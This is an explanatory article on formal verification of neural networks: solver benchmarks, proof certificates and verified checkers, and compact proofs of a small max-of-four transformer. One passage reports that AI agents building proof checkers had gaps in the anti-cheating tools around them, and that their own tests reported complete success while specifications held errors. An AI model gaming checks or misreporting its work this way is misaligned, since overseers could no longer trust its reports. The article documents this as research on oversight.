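Another solver, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. That result is hard to interpret because the benchmark's designers had removed images for which they could find a counterexample. A solver that wrongly answered "proved" could therefore easily go undetected, as Ladner and colleagues warn. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 37 million times as many weights as the larger of these transformers, so these results don't suggest that covering every case is feasible for a current language model.

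### Proofs around given inputs

Most proofs about image classifiers are local, meaning each covers small changes to one image. Researchers summarise them as *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a solver proves that no allowed change alters the label.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained image classifiers with a method designed to make such proofs possible. One of them labels 83.5% of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66.0% against changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design was much less accurate on unaltered images, at 57.2%, and its certified accuracy was 35.5%. Given 1,000 seconds per case, the solver failed to decide 2,994 of 60,000 cases across six such networks. On one network, it ran out of time on 14% of the images.

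A local proof covers every small variation of a tested image, which sampling can't do, but it doesn't cover new images. To estimate how many new images the network would handle robustly, people have to treat the test images as a random sample, with all the limits of sampling.

Solvers can cover an entire domain when it has few dimensions. In the competition's *cersyve* benchmark, solvers must determine whether safety conditions for simple control systems hold in every state within fixed limits. The systems have two to six dimensions, and the networks have 1,000 to 4,000 weights. Three solvers settled all 12 cases. Solvers have no comparable way to divide up the whole input space when the input is an image with thousands of pixel values.

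### Rounding

A proof usually concerns an ideal network that calculates with exact numbers, but the network people run stores most numbers with limited precision and rounds the result after each operation. Different machines can also add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different totals. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another.

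Since the organisers changed the rules in 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the stated region, and a fixed version of standard software computes the output. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the solver gets full points, but the counterexample can't overturn another solver's proof. These rules make the scoring reproducible, though borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

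Solvers round their own calculations too. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error regularly and rebuilt their equations if it exceeded one in a million, but acknowledged that this doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Many current solvers have the same weakness, as Isac and colleagues point out, although PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Rounding errors are typically tiny, so they matter most when a bound is close to its limit. In the hand-worked example, the gap between 2 and 2.5 would easily absorb them. (Programming errors in solvers are a separate problem, and one reason to make solvers produce certificates.)

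### Claims that nobody can write down

A perfect solver would still need a claim to prove. Robustness is popular partly because people can define it without saying what the inputs mean. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write it as a single line for a network f and a given input x₀:

for all x, if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ.

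In words, inputs within a distance ε of x₀ must give outputs within a distance δ of f(x₀). The formula doesn't require f(x₀) to be right, so a network that gives the same wrong answer everywhere satisfies it.

Proving properties beyond robustness requires defining which inputs matter, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that there is usually no precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive in use. For example, proving that a car's vision system recognises every pedestrian requires a rule for which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. Anyone who had that rule could use it to recognise pedestrians and would hardly need the network. Instead, people usually specify a collection of small regions around known examples.

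The safeNLP benchmark applies this substitute to language. Part of it concerns whether a chatbot can recognise that a user is asking if it is a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a vector, and a small network classifies a 30-number version of that vector. For a given sentence, the benchmark uses the smallest box that contains the vectors of all its generated rewordings. The solver must prove that the small network labels every point in the box correctly, or find a counterexample. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples.

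The 418 proofs apply only to the small classifier, not to the language model that produces the vectors. A rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box. A counterexample may also be a point that doesn't correspond to any sentence, in which case no user could encounter the failure.

The language in which people write claims for solvers has been part of the problem. The first version of VNN-LIB, the standard format, could refer to only one network at a time, and it needed a couple of thousand lines to state the one-line robustness formula for a small image. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and allows claims about several networks at once. This makes it easier to express claims that are already in mathematical form, but it doesn't supply a mathematical definition of a term like "dangerous advice".

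Even experts on a narrow system can state the wrong property. The engineers who designed the ACAS Xu software also wrote the properties for its networks. One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks. These occurred because the networks strongly tended to repeat the previous advice, even when the other aircraft was far away, and this turned out to be acceptable.

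## Certificates that let a small program recheck a solver's proof

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but when a solver reports that none exists, there is no input to test. A bug or rounding error could have made the solver rule out a case that contains a failure.

Even mature solvers make such mistakes. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a puzzle that z3, a widely used logic solver, gets wrong. The puzzle is to find a set B that contains 0, has no members outside {0, 1, 2, 3}, and has four members when combined with itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} is a solution, but z3 reports that no solution exists.

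*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) considers it close to infeasible to prove that a mature neural network solver's code is correct. Instead, the solver can write a *certificate* as it searches, and a separate checker can confirm it. This helps only if the checker is much simpler than the solver and people have strong reasons to trust the checker's code.

### Certificates for logic puzzles

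The idea comes from SAT solvers, which handle puzzles like 3-SAT, except that a condition can involve any number of variables. Each condition is a *clause*, a list of alternatives of which at least one must hold. Philipp gives an example with four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Each clause rules out one of the four possible assignments, so there is no solution. A certificate for this is a list of further clauses, each of which follows from the earlier ones. The last is the *empty clause*, which has no alternatives, so it can't be true. To check a new clause, the checker assumes it is false and looks for a contradiction. It uses only clauses with one alternative left, since that alternative must be true.

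The certificate here has two steps. Step 5 adds the clause "x" with the hint "1, 2". The checker assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 fail, so x must be true. Step 6 adds the empty clause with the hint "5, 3, 4". Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then makes y true, and clause 4 fails.

This format is LRAT. The older DRAT format lists new clauses without hints, so the checker has to search the earlier clauses for the ones it needs. In LRAT the hints name those clauses in order, which removes the search and makes the checker simple enough to prove correct. Another program can add the hints to a DRAT certificate afterwards, and nobody has to trust that program, because a wrong hint only makes a step fail. (Both formats also allow steps that add a clause which doesn't strictly follow, as long as it can't turn a solvable puzzle into an unsolvable one.)

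LRAT makes each step easy to check but does not reduce the number of steps. The 200-terabyte proof about colouring whole numbers was a DRAT proof. Philipp's collection of 206 LRAT certificates takes up 21 gigabytes, and the largest is 4.6 gigabytes.

### Certificates for neural networks

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extended the solver Marabou to write certificates for claims about networks. Marabou splits ReLUs into "on" and "off" cases, so the certificate is a tree that branches at each split. At each leaf, the certificate has to show why the linear constraints alone are contradictory.

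It does so with Farkas' lemma, a nineteenth-century-style piece of algebra about systems of linear inequalities. If such a system has no solution, one can always multiply the inequalities by suitable non-negative numbers and add them up so that every variable cancels and the result is plainly false, such as 0 ≤ −1. If the system is Av ≤ b, where v is the list of variables, the multipliers form a vector λ with

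λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

Finding λ means solving a linear program, but checking it takes only multiplication and addition.

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, one ReLU and one output:

h = ReLU(x), y = 2h − 3.

The claim is that y < 0. A counterexample would need y ≥ 0, which means 2h ≥ 3, or equivalently −2h ≤ −3. The solver splits on the ReLU.

If the ReLU is off, h ≤ 0. Multiplying this by 2 and adding it to −2h ≤ −3 gives

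−2h + 2h ≤ −3 + 0, so 0 ≤ −3.

If the ReLU is on, h = x, which gives h − x ≤ 0, and the input region gives x ≤ 1. Multiplying both by 2 and adding them to −2h ≤ −3 gives

−2h + 2(h − x) + 2x ≤ −3 + 0 + 2, so 0 ≤ −1.

Both results are false, so there is no counterexample. The certificate consists of one split and two vectors, (1, 2) and (1, 2, 2). A better solver would have derived that h never exceeds 1 and needed no split, so the size of a certificate depends partly on how the solver searched.

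The certificate must be able to express the negated claim. This version of Farkas' lemma allows only "at most" (≤) inequalities, so it cannot directly express m < 0, where m is a safety margin. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses m ≤ −1/12 instead. A certificate against that condition excludes only violations of at least 1/12, and excluding smaller ones requires a separate argument.

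For a full tree, the checker first confirms that the root matches the network and the claim. It then confirms that every branching covers both the "on" and the "off" case of a ReLU in the network. At each leaf, it multiplies out the vector. It doesn't have to choose splits, solve linear programs or do any division.

Real certificates also contain *lemmas*, because solvers use the ReLUs to tighten bounds without splitting. Suppose z = ReLU(s) and the solver has shown that z ≤ 5. Then s ≤ 5, which follows from the shape of the ReLU and can't be derived by summing linear constraints. The certificate therefore records the new bound, a vector that proves z ≤ 5, and the name of the rule the solver applied. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

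Isac and colleagues tested this on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, where Marabou reported 113 properties as proved. The certificates had about 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 per property. The checker accepted 97 of the 113 certificates completely and rejected 77 leaves in the other 16. They gave the rejected leaves to cvc5, a logic solver with more reliable arithmetic, which proved each one within 20 seconds. Marabou's answers were therefore correct, and the errors in its certificates probably came from rounding.

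Writing the certificates added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average, and checking them was usually considerably faster than solving. But the researchers had switched off several of Marabou's methods for computing bounds because they couldn't yet produce certificates for them, so the slowdown compared with Marabou at full speed was presumably larger.

### Making certificates smaller

Marabou records lemmas as it finds them, before it is clear which ones the final proof needs. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), the solver works backwards whenever it closes a leaf. It identifies the bounds the leaf's vector uses, keeps the lemmas that established them, and repeats this for the vectors that prove those lemmas. It can delete any lemma it never reaches.

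More lemmas can be dropped because many contradictions have slack. In the worked example, the "on" leaf ends in 0 ≤ −1. Suppose the original constraint had been x ≤ 1.4 and the solver had needed a lemma to tighten it to x ≤ 1. With the looser bound, the sum is 0 ≤ −0.2, which is still false, so the certificate doesn't need the lemma. The simplest version of the method drops the lemmas that contribute least to the contradiction until no slack is left. Another version first tries to drop lemmas that depend on many others, since this may make those others unnecessary too.

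The table gives average results for that second version, with size measured as the number of vectors in the certificate.

| Benchmark | Nonlinear neurons per network | Vectors before | Vectors after | Checking time | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,000 | 53,100 | −88% | +8% |
| cersyve (control systems) | 65 to 198 | 163,600 | 51,500 | −80% | +20% |
| CORA (handwritten digits) | 1,750 | 49,200 | 11,500 | −78% | +10% |
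| MaxLeaky (wine types) | 112 | 55,300 | 34,800 | −29% | −1% |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,500 | 8,000 | −66% | +7% |
| safeNLP | 128 | 55,100 | 10,100 | −84% | +8% |

Rechecking an unminimised certificate can take longer than the original search, even though each step is simple. For the digit classifier, the largest of the six networks, the check took 27 minutes on average, while solving took 21. Minimising the certificate cut the check to about six minutes.

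These averages cover only cases that every version of the method solved, which leaves out many of the largest certificates. When Marabou kept every lemma, 57 of 180 ACAS Xu cases ran out of memory at 16 gigabytes. Deleting unreached lemmas, without using up the slack, eliminated all 57 failures and raised the number of certified proofs from 82 to 107, though 29 cases then ran out of time. On safeNLP, with 2 gigabytes of memory, about a fifth of the 1,080 cases still failed after minimisation. Isac and colleagues used only four competition benchmarks, which they write are all the ones Marabou can reasonably scale to while producing certificates.

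Minimisation removes lemmas but has to keep every leaf, because an unproved leaf could contain a counterexample. Reducing the number of leaves requires splitting less often. Elboher and colleagues propose to do this by merging neurons and certifying the smaller network that results. One part of the certificate proves the claim for the smaller network, and the other proves that the smaller network's range of possible outputs always includes the original's output. A fast solver that doesn't produce certificates can first find a smaller network for which the claim holds, so that Marabou attempts a certificate only when it is likely to succeed. Elboher and colleagues expect much smaller certificates but have not yet measured any.

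Solvers can also avoid proving the same thing twice. Gokavarapu proposes merging bounds from two branches into a lemma for their parent, which other parts of the search can use. In his example, h is at most 0 in one branch and at most 1 in the other, so it is at most 1 in the whole region. He proves that such merging is valid but only outlines a way to test whether it helps.

A solver can reuse work between separate claims. It has to try one region after another to find how far an image can change before its label changes. A combination of on/off choices that is impossible in a large region is also impossible in any smaller region inside it. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*. Their version of Marabou remembers such combinations and skips them in later searches, which made it up to 1.9 times faster. The experiments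 didn't measure certificates. A certificate for a later claim would still have to include or refer to a proof that each skipped combination is impossible.

### Proving the checker correct

Marabou's first checker was a C++ program that used rounded arithmetic, so a rounding error could in principle affect both the solver and the check. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote it in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them in the same language. The new checker, Imarabou, uses exact arithmetic.

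They proved the checker's core correct, meaning that if it accepts a vector, the linear constraints have no solution. They also proved several facts about how the checker handles trees, including parts of the argument that the splits cover every case, but they have not yet proved the whole program correct. The checker is slower than the C++ version. Isac and colleagues leave checking the lemmas with this kind of checker to future work. This is a large gap, since on ACAS Xu more than 80% of the vectors in an unminimised certificate belong to lemmas.

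Proving a checker correct used to take experts a long time, which is one reason so few proven checkers exist. Philipp had AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, write checkers for several kinds of logic solver and prove them correct. For most certificate formats, the agents wrote a slow reference checker in the proof assistant Isabelle and a fast one in the programming language Rust, which they verified with the tool Verus. A person reviewed the specifications, which define what it means for a checker to be correct, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs.

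Verus relies on z3, so the fast checkers at first depended on a solver they were meant to replace. To remove this dependence, the agents extended z3 to write certificates. The checkers then certified all 3,726 answers that Verus had needed from z3, most of them for the proofs about the checkers themselves. This check isn't circular, because a checker that doesn't depend on Verus also accepted every certificate.

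The verified LRAT checker runs as fast as the best unverified one on a single processor thread and takes 38% of that time on eight, so a correctness proof doesn't have to make a checker slow. But these checkers are no longer small. The three written in Rust have 87,245 lines including their proofs, and people trust them because of those proofs rather than because anyone can read the code.

Comparing checkers also exposed errors in established ones. The LRAT checker distributed with drat-trim, a standard tool, accepted an empty clause with no hints, and so accepted a false proof that a puzzle with an obvious solution has none. The drat-trim program itself misread the number −010 as −8 because it took the leading zero to mean base eight, so it also accepted a false proof. The verified checkers rejected both proofs.

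When Philipp planted defects, the verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the tests exposed six gaps in the tools meant to keep the agents from cheating. One planted change made a checker print "VERIFIED" for a certificate it had rejected, which was possible because the correctness proof didn't cover the code that prints the verdict. Philipp closed the gaps, but the agents all use models from one family and may share blind spots.

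The agents' own tests were poor evidence of correctness. Four of six independent reviews found errors in one specification while the software built on it reported complete success. In the last of those four reviews, the reviewer used the error to get a false statement accepted as certified.

Philipp's certificates include Farkas vectors like the ones at the leaves of a network's proof tree. But he tested the checkers on claims about ordinary programs and logic puzzles, so it is not yet known how well they would work on certificates from a network solver.

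### What a valid certificate leaves open

A valid certificate may prove the wrong claim. Philipp found that Sundance, a new solver that writes certificates, ignored commands to withdraw an assumption. If the only contradiction involved a withdrawn assumption, Sundance reported that the problem had no solution and wrote a valid certificate for a problem that still included the assumption. A checker can catch this error only by reading the original problem itself.

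A certificate holds only for the network as the solver interprets it. Solvers usually read networks in a standard file format named ONNX, which has no formal definition. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that its documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in a single sentence and doesn't specify the mathematics. The software that runs the network might therefore interpret the same file differently from the solver.

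Certificate size will probably remain a problem in general. Isac and colleagues note that a method that always produced certificates bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size would prove that NP = coNP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Particular networks can still have short certificates, but the number of leaves grows with the number of splits.

A certificate also does not help anyone understand the network. An average ACAS Xu certificate still has about 53,000 vectors after minimisation, and they are no more enlightening than Reluplex's 37,000 cases. Cryptographers can convince someone that a logic puzzle has no solution without revealing the proof, so a person can be sure of a result without learning anything about why it is true. A much shorter proof would need an argument that covers many cases at once, and finding one usually requires knowing something about how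 the network works.

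## Shorter proofs from understanding a model: the max-of-four transformer

Gross and colleagues tested whether understanding a network lets people prove something about it without checking every case. They used a very simple transformer that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. A computer can check all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs, so the researchers could compare the accuracy guaranteed by each shorter proof with the exact accuracy.

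### A general argument and a computation

The claim has the form

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b,

where M is the model, t is an input, l is the right answer, f is a scoring rule and E is the average over some distribution of inputs. In this study every sequence is equally likely, and f gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The claim is therefore that the model's accuracy is at least b. Solvers mostly prove that a network makes no mistake in a small region around one input. This claim covers all the inputs at once but allows some mistakes.

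For each proof, the researchers write a program C that takes a model's weights and returns a number, then prove that this number is never more than the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running C on a model M therefore proves the claim for b = C(M). In the brute-force proof, C runs the model on every sequence and counts the right answers. Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), a set of slides on the method, gives this program in a few lines of Python and leaves the proof that it works as an exercise.

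Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the amount of computation needed to run C, because the mathematical argument doesn't get longer when the model gets bigger. They don't count the work of finding the proof, just as a solver's search doesn't count towards the length of its certificate. They measure tightness by dividing b by the true accuracy.

These proofs require more trust than proofs checked by Lean's kernel, because the researchers wrote the mathematical arguments on paper and C is an ordinary program that rounds its calculations. They expect existing methods to account for the difference between rounded and exact arithmetic, but leave that to future work.

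In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross, who led the study, described to Filan a baseline for judging the proofs. Someone who knows nothing about the model can run it on half of the sequences and prove an accuracy of about 50%, or run it on none and prove an accuracy of at least 0%. The bound grows in proportion to the work, so a four-millionth of the work of brute force would guarantee an accuracy of only about one in four million. A proof that gives a much higher bound for the same work has to exploit some regularity in the model.

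### How the model finds the largest number

The model has 8,320 weights and a single attention layer, with no ReLUs. Each number is a *token*, a symbol with no built-in size, so the model has to learn from examples that 40 is larger than 39. It gives its answer after reading the last token, q. It computes an attention score a(q, t) for each token t in the sequence, including q itself, and converts the four scores into shares that add up to 1:

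share of t = exp(a(q, t)) / (the sum of exp(a(q, t′)) over all four tokens t′).

Every token t also has 64 numbers w(t, j), one for each possible answer j. For each answer, the model averages these numbers over the four tokens, weighted by their shares, and adds a number u(q, j) that comes directly from the last token. The model outputs the answer with the highest total.

Three 64-by-64 tables therefore determine almost everything the model does. The attention table contains the scores a, the copying table the numbers w, and the direct table the numbers u. (Interpretability researchers call these the QK circuit, the OV circuit and the direct path.) Two smaller tables adjust for a token's position in the sequence, but they have little effect. When the researchers set the positional part of attention to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

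They trained 151 models from different random starting weights, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of all possible sequences. They studied one model closely, then confirmed the main findings on the rest. In the attention table, the score rises by about 1.24 each time the token goes up by one, almost regardless of the last token. Each number therefore gets about exp(1.24) ≈ 3.5 times as much attention as the number just below it. In the sequence 5, 40, 12, 37, the 40 gets about 41 times as much attention as the 37, and nearly 98% of the total.

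In the copying table, a token mostly raises the total for the answer equal to itself. This fails for roughly the seven smallest tokens, but the failure matters only if all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one sequence in 7,000. The explanation is therefore that the model attends mostly to the largest number and copies it.

### Assuming the worst about everything else

This explanation leaves out small effects, such as position, the direct table and attention to smaller numbers. Researchers often test an explanation by *ablation*, replacing the parts of the model it leaves out with zeros, averages or values from other inputs. If the behaviour persists, those parts probably weren't important, though other replacement values might have disrupted it.

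Gross and colleagues instead use *pessimal ablation*, which replaces the unexplained parts with the values that hurt performance most. The real values can't do more harm than these, so if the model still gives the right answer after the replacement, that proves it gives the right answer with the real values.

Gross compared the extra work to proving that a person will grow. To explain growth, a biologist would normally describe the processes that produce it. To prove that the person will grow, the biologist would also have to show that nothing in the body acts like any of the poisons that could kill them, including those lethal in tiny doses. Gross told Filan that interpretability researchers spend little time on this kind of question.

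A proof also has to exclude worst cases that can't happen. If C could divide the attention in any way, the worst choice would be to give the largest number none, and the bound would be 0%. The researchers therefore had to describe, at least roughly, which divisions of attention are possible, using a description that takes little compute to work with.

### The cubic proof

Suppose the largest number is m and the last one is q, and consider a wrong answer j. For each token t, define

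h(t) = exp(a(q, t)) · [w(t, j) − w(t, m) + u(q, j) − u(q, m)].

The bracket measures how strongly the model would favour the wrong answer if it attended only to t, and the factor in front is t's attention weight before normalization. Normalization divides all four weights by the same positive number, so it can't change which answer the model prefers. If position has no effect, the model prefers m to j exactly when the four values of h have a negative sum.

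Now take the sequence x, 40, y, 15, where x and y are both smaller than 40. Its total is

h(40) + h(15) + h(x) + h(y),

which is the average of the totals for x, 40, x, 15 and y, 40, y, 15. If both of those totals are negative, so is their average. A model that answers correctly on the two sequences with a repeated number must therefore also answer correctly on the mixed one.

A *pure sequence* contains at most three different tokens: the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues prove a more general version of this argument that also handles the effects of position. With this result, C needs to test only pure sequences to draw conclusions about all the others.

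For example, if the largest number is 40 and the last is 15, C tests each number from 0 to 39 as the repeated number. Suppose 38 of them pass. Then each of the two remaining places can hold any of those 38, which gives 38² = 1,444 combinations, and the 40 can be in any of the first three positions. So 40 tests prove that the model is right on 4,332 of the 4,800 sequences of this kind.

About 179,000 tests replace 16.8 million runs of the model. Each test also takes much less computation than a run, because C computes the tables once and then looks up their entries. The work falls from about 2^47 operations to about 2^25, and the average bound is 95.3%. The proof is called cubic because the work grows with the cube of the number of different tokens in the vocabulary.

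Since the true accuracy is 99.92%, the model gets nearly all of the unproved sequences right. C fails to prove them partly because it assumes the tokens are in the worst order. It also picks the worst-case wrong answer separately for different parts of the calculation, so it can add up worst cases that never occur together.

According to Gross, this proof requires knowing only that the model gets the right answer by attending to a single token. It isn't necessary to know that attention increases with the size of the number, or why.

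The advantage over brute force increases with sequence length. For the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times as many as it took to train GPT-3. The cubic proof takes about 2^29 operations and less than two minutes. Its average bound is 94.1% for five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for 20. For these longer sequences, the researchers could only estimate the true accuracy by sampling, and the estimate for 20 numbers was 99.5%.

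Because C bounds accuracy separately for different groups of sequences, people can also recompute the overall bound for other distributions by reweighting the groups. This partly addresses random testing's weakness with unfamiliar inputs, though the overall bound may be much lower if the new distribution favours groups for which C's bounds are low.

### The sub-cubic proofs

A large language model may have a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so there are about 10^14 combinations of three tokens. To avoid work on that scale, the researchers designed 100 *sub-cubic* proofs, which can cover every pair of tokens but not every combination of three.

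The shorter proofs rely on the fact that larger numbers get more attention. Proof C groups together all the numbers that are at least a given gap below the largest, instead of testing each one individually. It assumes that the group draws the most attention any member could and, separately, does the most harm any member could.

The harm a smaller number does depends heavily on how far it is below the largest. In the model the researchers studied most closely, attending only to a smaller number would typically favour some wrong answer by up to about 43 points, while attending to the largest typically favours the right answer by at least 7. A number just below the largest gets about a third of the attention, which reduces the 43 points to about 13, still enough to outweigh the 7. A number three below the largest does only about 1.1 points of harm, and one four below does about 0.3.

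C therefore gives up on sequences in which another number is too close to the largest without being equal to it. On the closely studied model, the required gaps are usually between 1 and 5, and C gives up on about 6.9% of all sequences in this step alone. A slow search finds suitable gaps in advance, and C only has to confirm that they work. The simplest version of that search takes longer than brute force, though the researchers expect it would be easy to speed up. So a short proof may not save work overall if people only need to check one small model once.

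### The "mean+diff" trick

The sub-cubic proofs also save work by bounding different parts of the calculation separately. Suppose a total is the sum of f(x, y) and g(y, z), where x, y and z can each take 64 values. Finding the smallest total directly means trying 262,144 combinations, while minimizing f and g separately means trying only 4,096 for each. Adding the two minima gives a valid lower bound, but it may be lower than the smallest possible total, because f and g may reach their minima at different values of y and the total must use the same y in both.

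For example, let

f = 10y and g = −10y + z,

where y is 0 or 1 and z is 0 or 0.1. The sum is always z, so the true minimum is 0. But f is smallest when y = 0, where it equals 0, while g is smallest when y = 1 and z = 0, where it equals −10. The naive bound is therefore −10.

The "mean+diff" trick averages g over z and moves that average over to f before taking the minima. Writing ḡ(y) for the average, the bound is

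min(f + g) ≥ min[f(x, y) + ḡ(y)] + min[g(y, z) − ḡ(y)].

Here ḡ(y) = −10y + 0.05. The first bracket is 0.05 for both values of y. The second is z − 0.05, which is at least −0.05. The new bound is 0.05 − 0.05 = 0, the true minimum.

The inequality always holds, but it helps only if g varies much less with z than with y. Otherwise it can make the bound worse. Using it well therefore requires knowing which variables have little effect. In this model the last token has little influence on how attention is divided, so averaging over it loses little. The averaging raised the average sub-cubic bound from 34.9% to 70.2%, with about 2^21 operations in both cases.

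### Replacing tables with simpler ones

Some of the sub-cubic proofs also replace whole tables with simpler ones. A table has *rank one* if every entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column, as in a multiplication table. A standard method, singular value decomposition, splits any table into a sum of rank-one tables and gives the size of each, called its singular value.

The largest singular value of the attention table is about 7,800 and the next is about 13, so a rank-one table, which takes only 128 numbers to describe, approximates all 4,096 entries well. The half of those numbers that describe the last token are nearly constant, while the rest, which describe the tokens it attends to, increase with the token's size. This matches the researchers' explanation that the model attends more to larger tokens, almost regardless of the last token.

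The attention table isn't stored in the model, so it has to be computed by multiplying four matrices. This takes work proportional to v²d, where v is the vocabulary size and d is the model's width, the length of the lists of numbers it works with. Finding a rank-one approximation to the table takes work proportional to vd². This reduces the work by a factor of roughly v/d, which is only 2 here, since v is 64 and d is 32.

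C still has to bound the error in the approximation. If a table is the product of two matrices A and B, the entries in row r of the table differ from each other by at most

Σₖ |A(r, k)| · spread(k),

where spread(k) is the largest minus the smallest entry in row k of B. C can compute each spread once and reuse it for every row of A, so it doesn't have to multiply the matrices.

For the direct table, the accuracy a proof can guarantee depends heavily on the error bound. The table's entries are small, so C only needs to confirm, with little computation, that they can't change many answers. The low-rank proof for this table guarantees 63.3% accuracy with the spread method, but only about 0.0003% with a cruder bound, or roughly 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. These are probably the sequences that repeat one number four times, except for the smallest numbers, which the model fails to copy.

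The table compares the main proofs, with bounds averaged over all 151 models. In the growth rates, k is the length of the sequence.

| Proof | Fact about the model that it uses | How the work grows | Operations | Average bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | vᵏ⁺¹kd | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The right answer comes from attending to one token | v³k² | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Larger numbers get more attention, whatever the last token is | v²k² + v²d | 2^21 | 70.2% |
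| Low-rank attention | The attention table is close to rank one | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 2^22 | 67.5% |
| Low-rank direct table | The direct table is small and simple | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2^21 | 63.3% |
| Low-rank attention and direct table | Both of the above | v²k² + vd² + vd + v²d | 2^21 | 61.0% |
| Quadratic attention | The matrices behind the attention table are themselves simple | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2^21 | 31.6% |
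| Quadratic attention and direct table | The same, and the direct table is simple | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2^21 | 28.3% |

The "quadratic" proofs avoid multiplying out the matrices behind the attention table, so the computation for that part grows only in proportion to its number of weights. Their bounds are much looser as a result, because the worst-case error grows as C tracks it through each matrix.

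At this size, the last five proofs in the table are no shorter than the basic sub-cubic proof, at least when rounded to the nearest power of two, and their bounds are looser. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the extra pieces of understanding they use shorten a proof in practice. Their advantage is that some parts of the work would grow more slowly with a larger vocabulary.

### Whether the proofs carry over to other models

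Since the mathematical arguments hold for any weights, the researchers could run the same programs on all 151 models without studying each one. The cubic bound varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. This suggests that the models learned similar algorithms, and that people need to do the difficult reasoning only once for a family of networks.

The sub-cubic results are a little less reassuring. One version of the low-rank attention proof guaranteed 78.4% on the model that the researchers had studied closely, but only 66.1% on average, a difference of about three and a half standard deviations. The researchers may have partly fitted the method to that model, though the model could also be unusually easy to bound.

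### Whether short proofs require understanding

To compare the length of a proof with the understanding behind it, Gross and colleagues defined *unexplained dimensionality*. This is the number of values the proof still has to look up in the model, assuming the structure it relies on is real. For example, a function that assigns two numbers to each of 64 tokens counts as 128 dimensions.

Brute force treats the model as a function from 64⁴ sequences to 64 totals, which leaves 64⁵ = 2^30 unexplained dimensions. The cubic proof uses the three large tables and the two small ones, which together have 12,800 entries, or about 2^14. The sub-cubic proofs leave about 2^12 or 2^13. Across the 102 proofs, those with fewer unexplained dimensions tend to be shorter.

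That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The measure counts the values that C has to go through, and going through more values also makes a proof longer, so the measure would be related to proof length even if nobody understood the model. The 102 proofs also aren't independent data points, and most of the pattern comes from the differences between brute force, the cubic proof and the sub-cubic proofs as a group. Gross and colleagues call the correlation "suggestive".

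Their other test compares proofs of the same kind on different models. If the rank-one approximation to the attention table is more accurate, a proof that relies on it should give a tighter bound. They measured accuracy by the ratio of the largest singular value to the second largest, which averages about 620. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the best-fitting line was

b / true accuracy = 0.00020 × ratio + 0.44, with R² = 0.41.

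The ratio therefore accounts for about 41% of the variation in the bound between models. Going from one standard deviation below the average ratio to one above it raises the bound by about 5 percentage points. In the experiments with longer sequences or a larger vocabulary, R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

This is better evidence, because it keeps the method and roughly the length of the proof fixed. But the strategy with the clearest trend bounds the error using the largest singular value of what the approximation leaves out, so a better approximation almost automatically gives a smaller error and a tighter bound. The result confirms that inaccuracies in an explanation loosen the bound proved from it, which is useful if people want to grade explanations, but it doesn't show that more understanding generally leads to tighter bounds.

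Across all the proofs, those that use more understanding tend to give looser bounds. The researchers identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses in the combined data. Within a group of similar proofs, a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound. But the proofs that use the most understanding also simplify the model most, and each simplification loses some information.

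In the interview with Filan, Gross makes the stronger claim that finding reasonably short proofs is "understanding-complete", meaning that nobody could find them without understanding the model. The study supports this only if "understanding" means exploiting some structure in the weights. A program could find the rank-one approximation to the attention table and use it in a proof without anyone noticing that the approximation represents the size of a number. Gross and colleagues point out that the proof doesn't need this observation, so an automated search for short proofs wouldn't necessarily produce it.

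People can still learn facts about a model from short proofs. For instance, C can replace every row of the direct table with the average row without loosening the bound much, which shows that the last token barely affects what the direct table contributes. But the researchers had studied the model before they wrote the proofs, and they acknowledge that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights.

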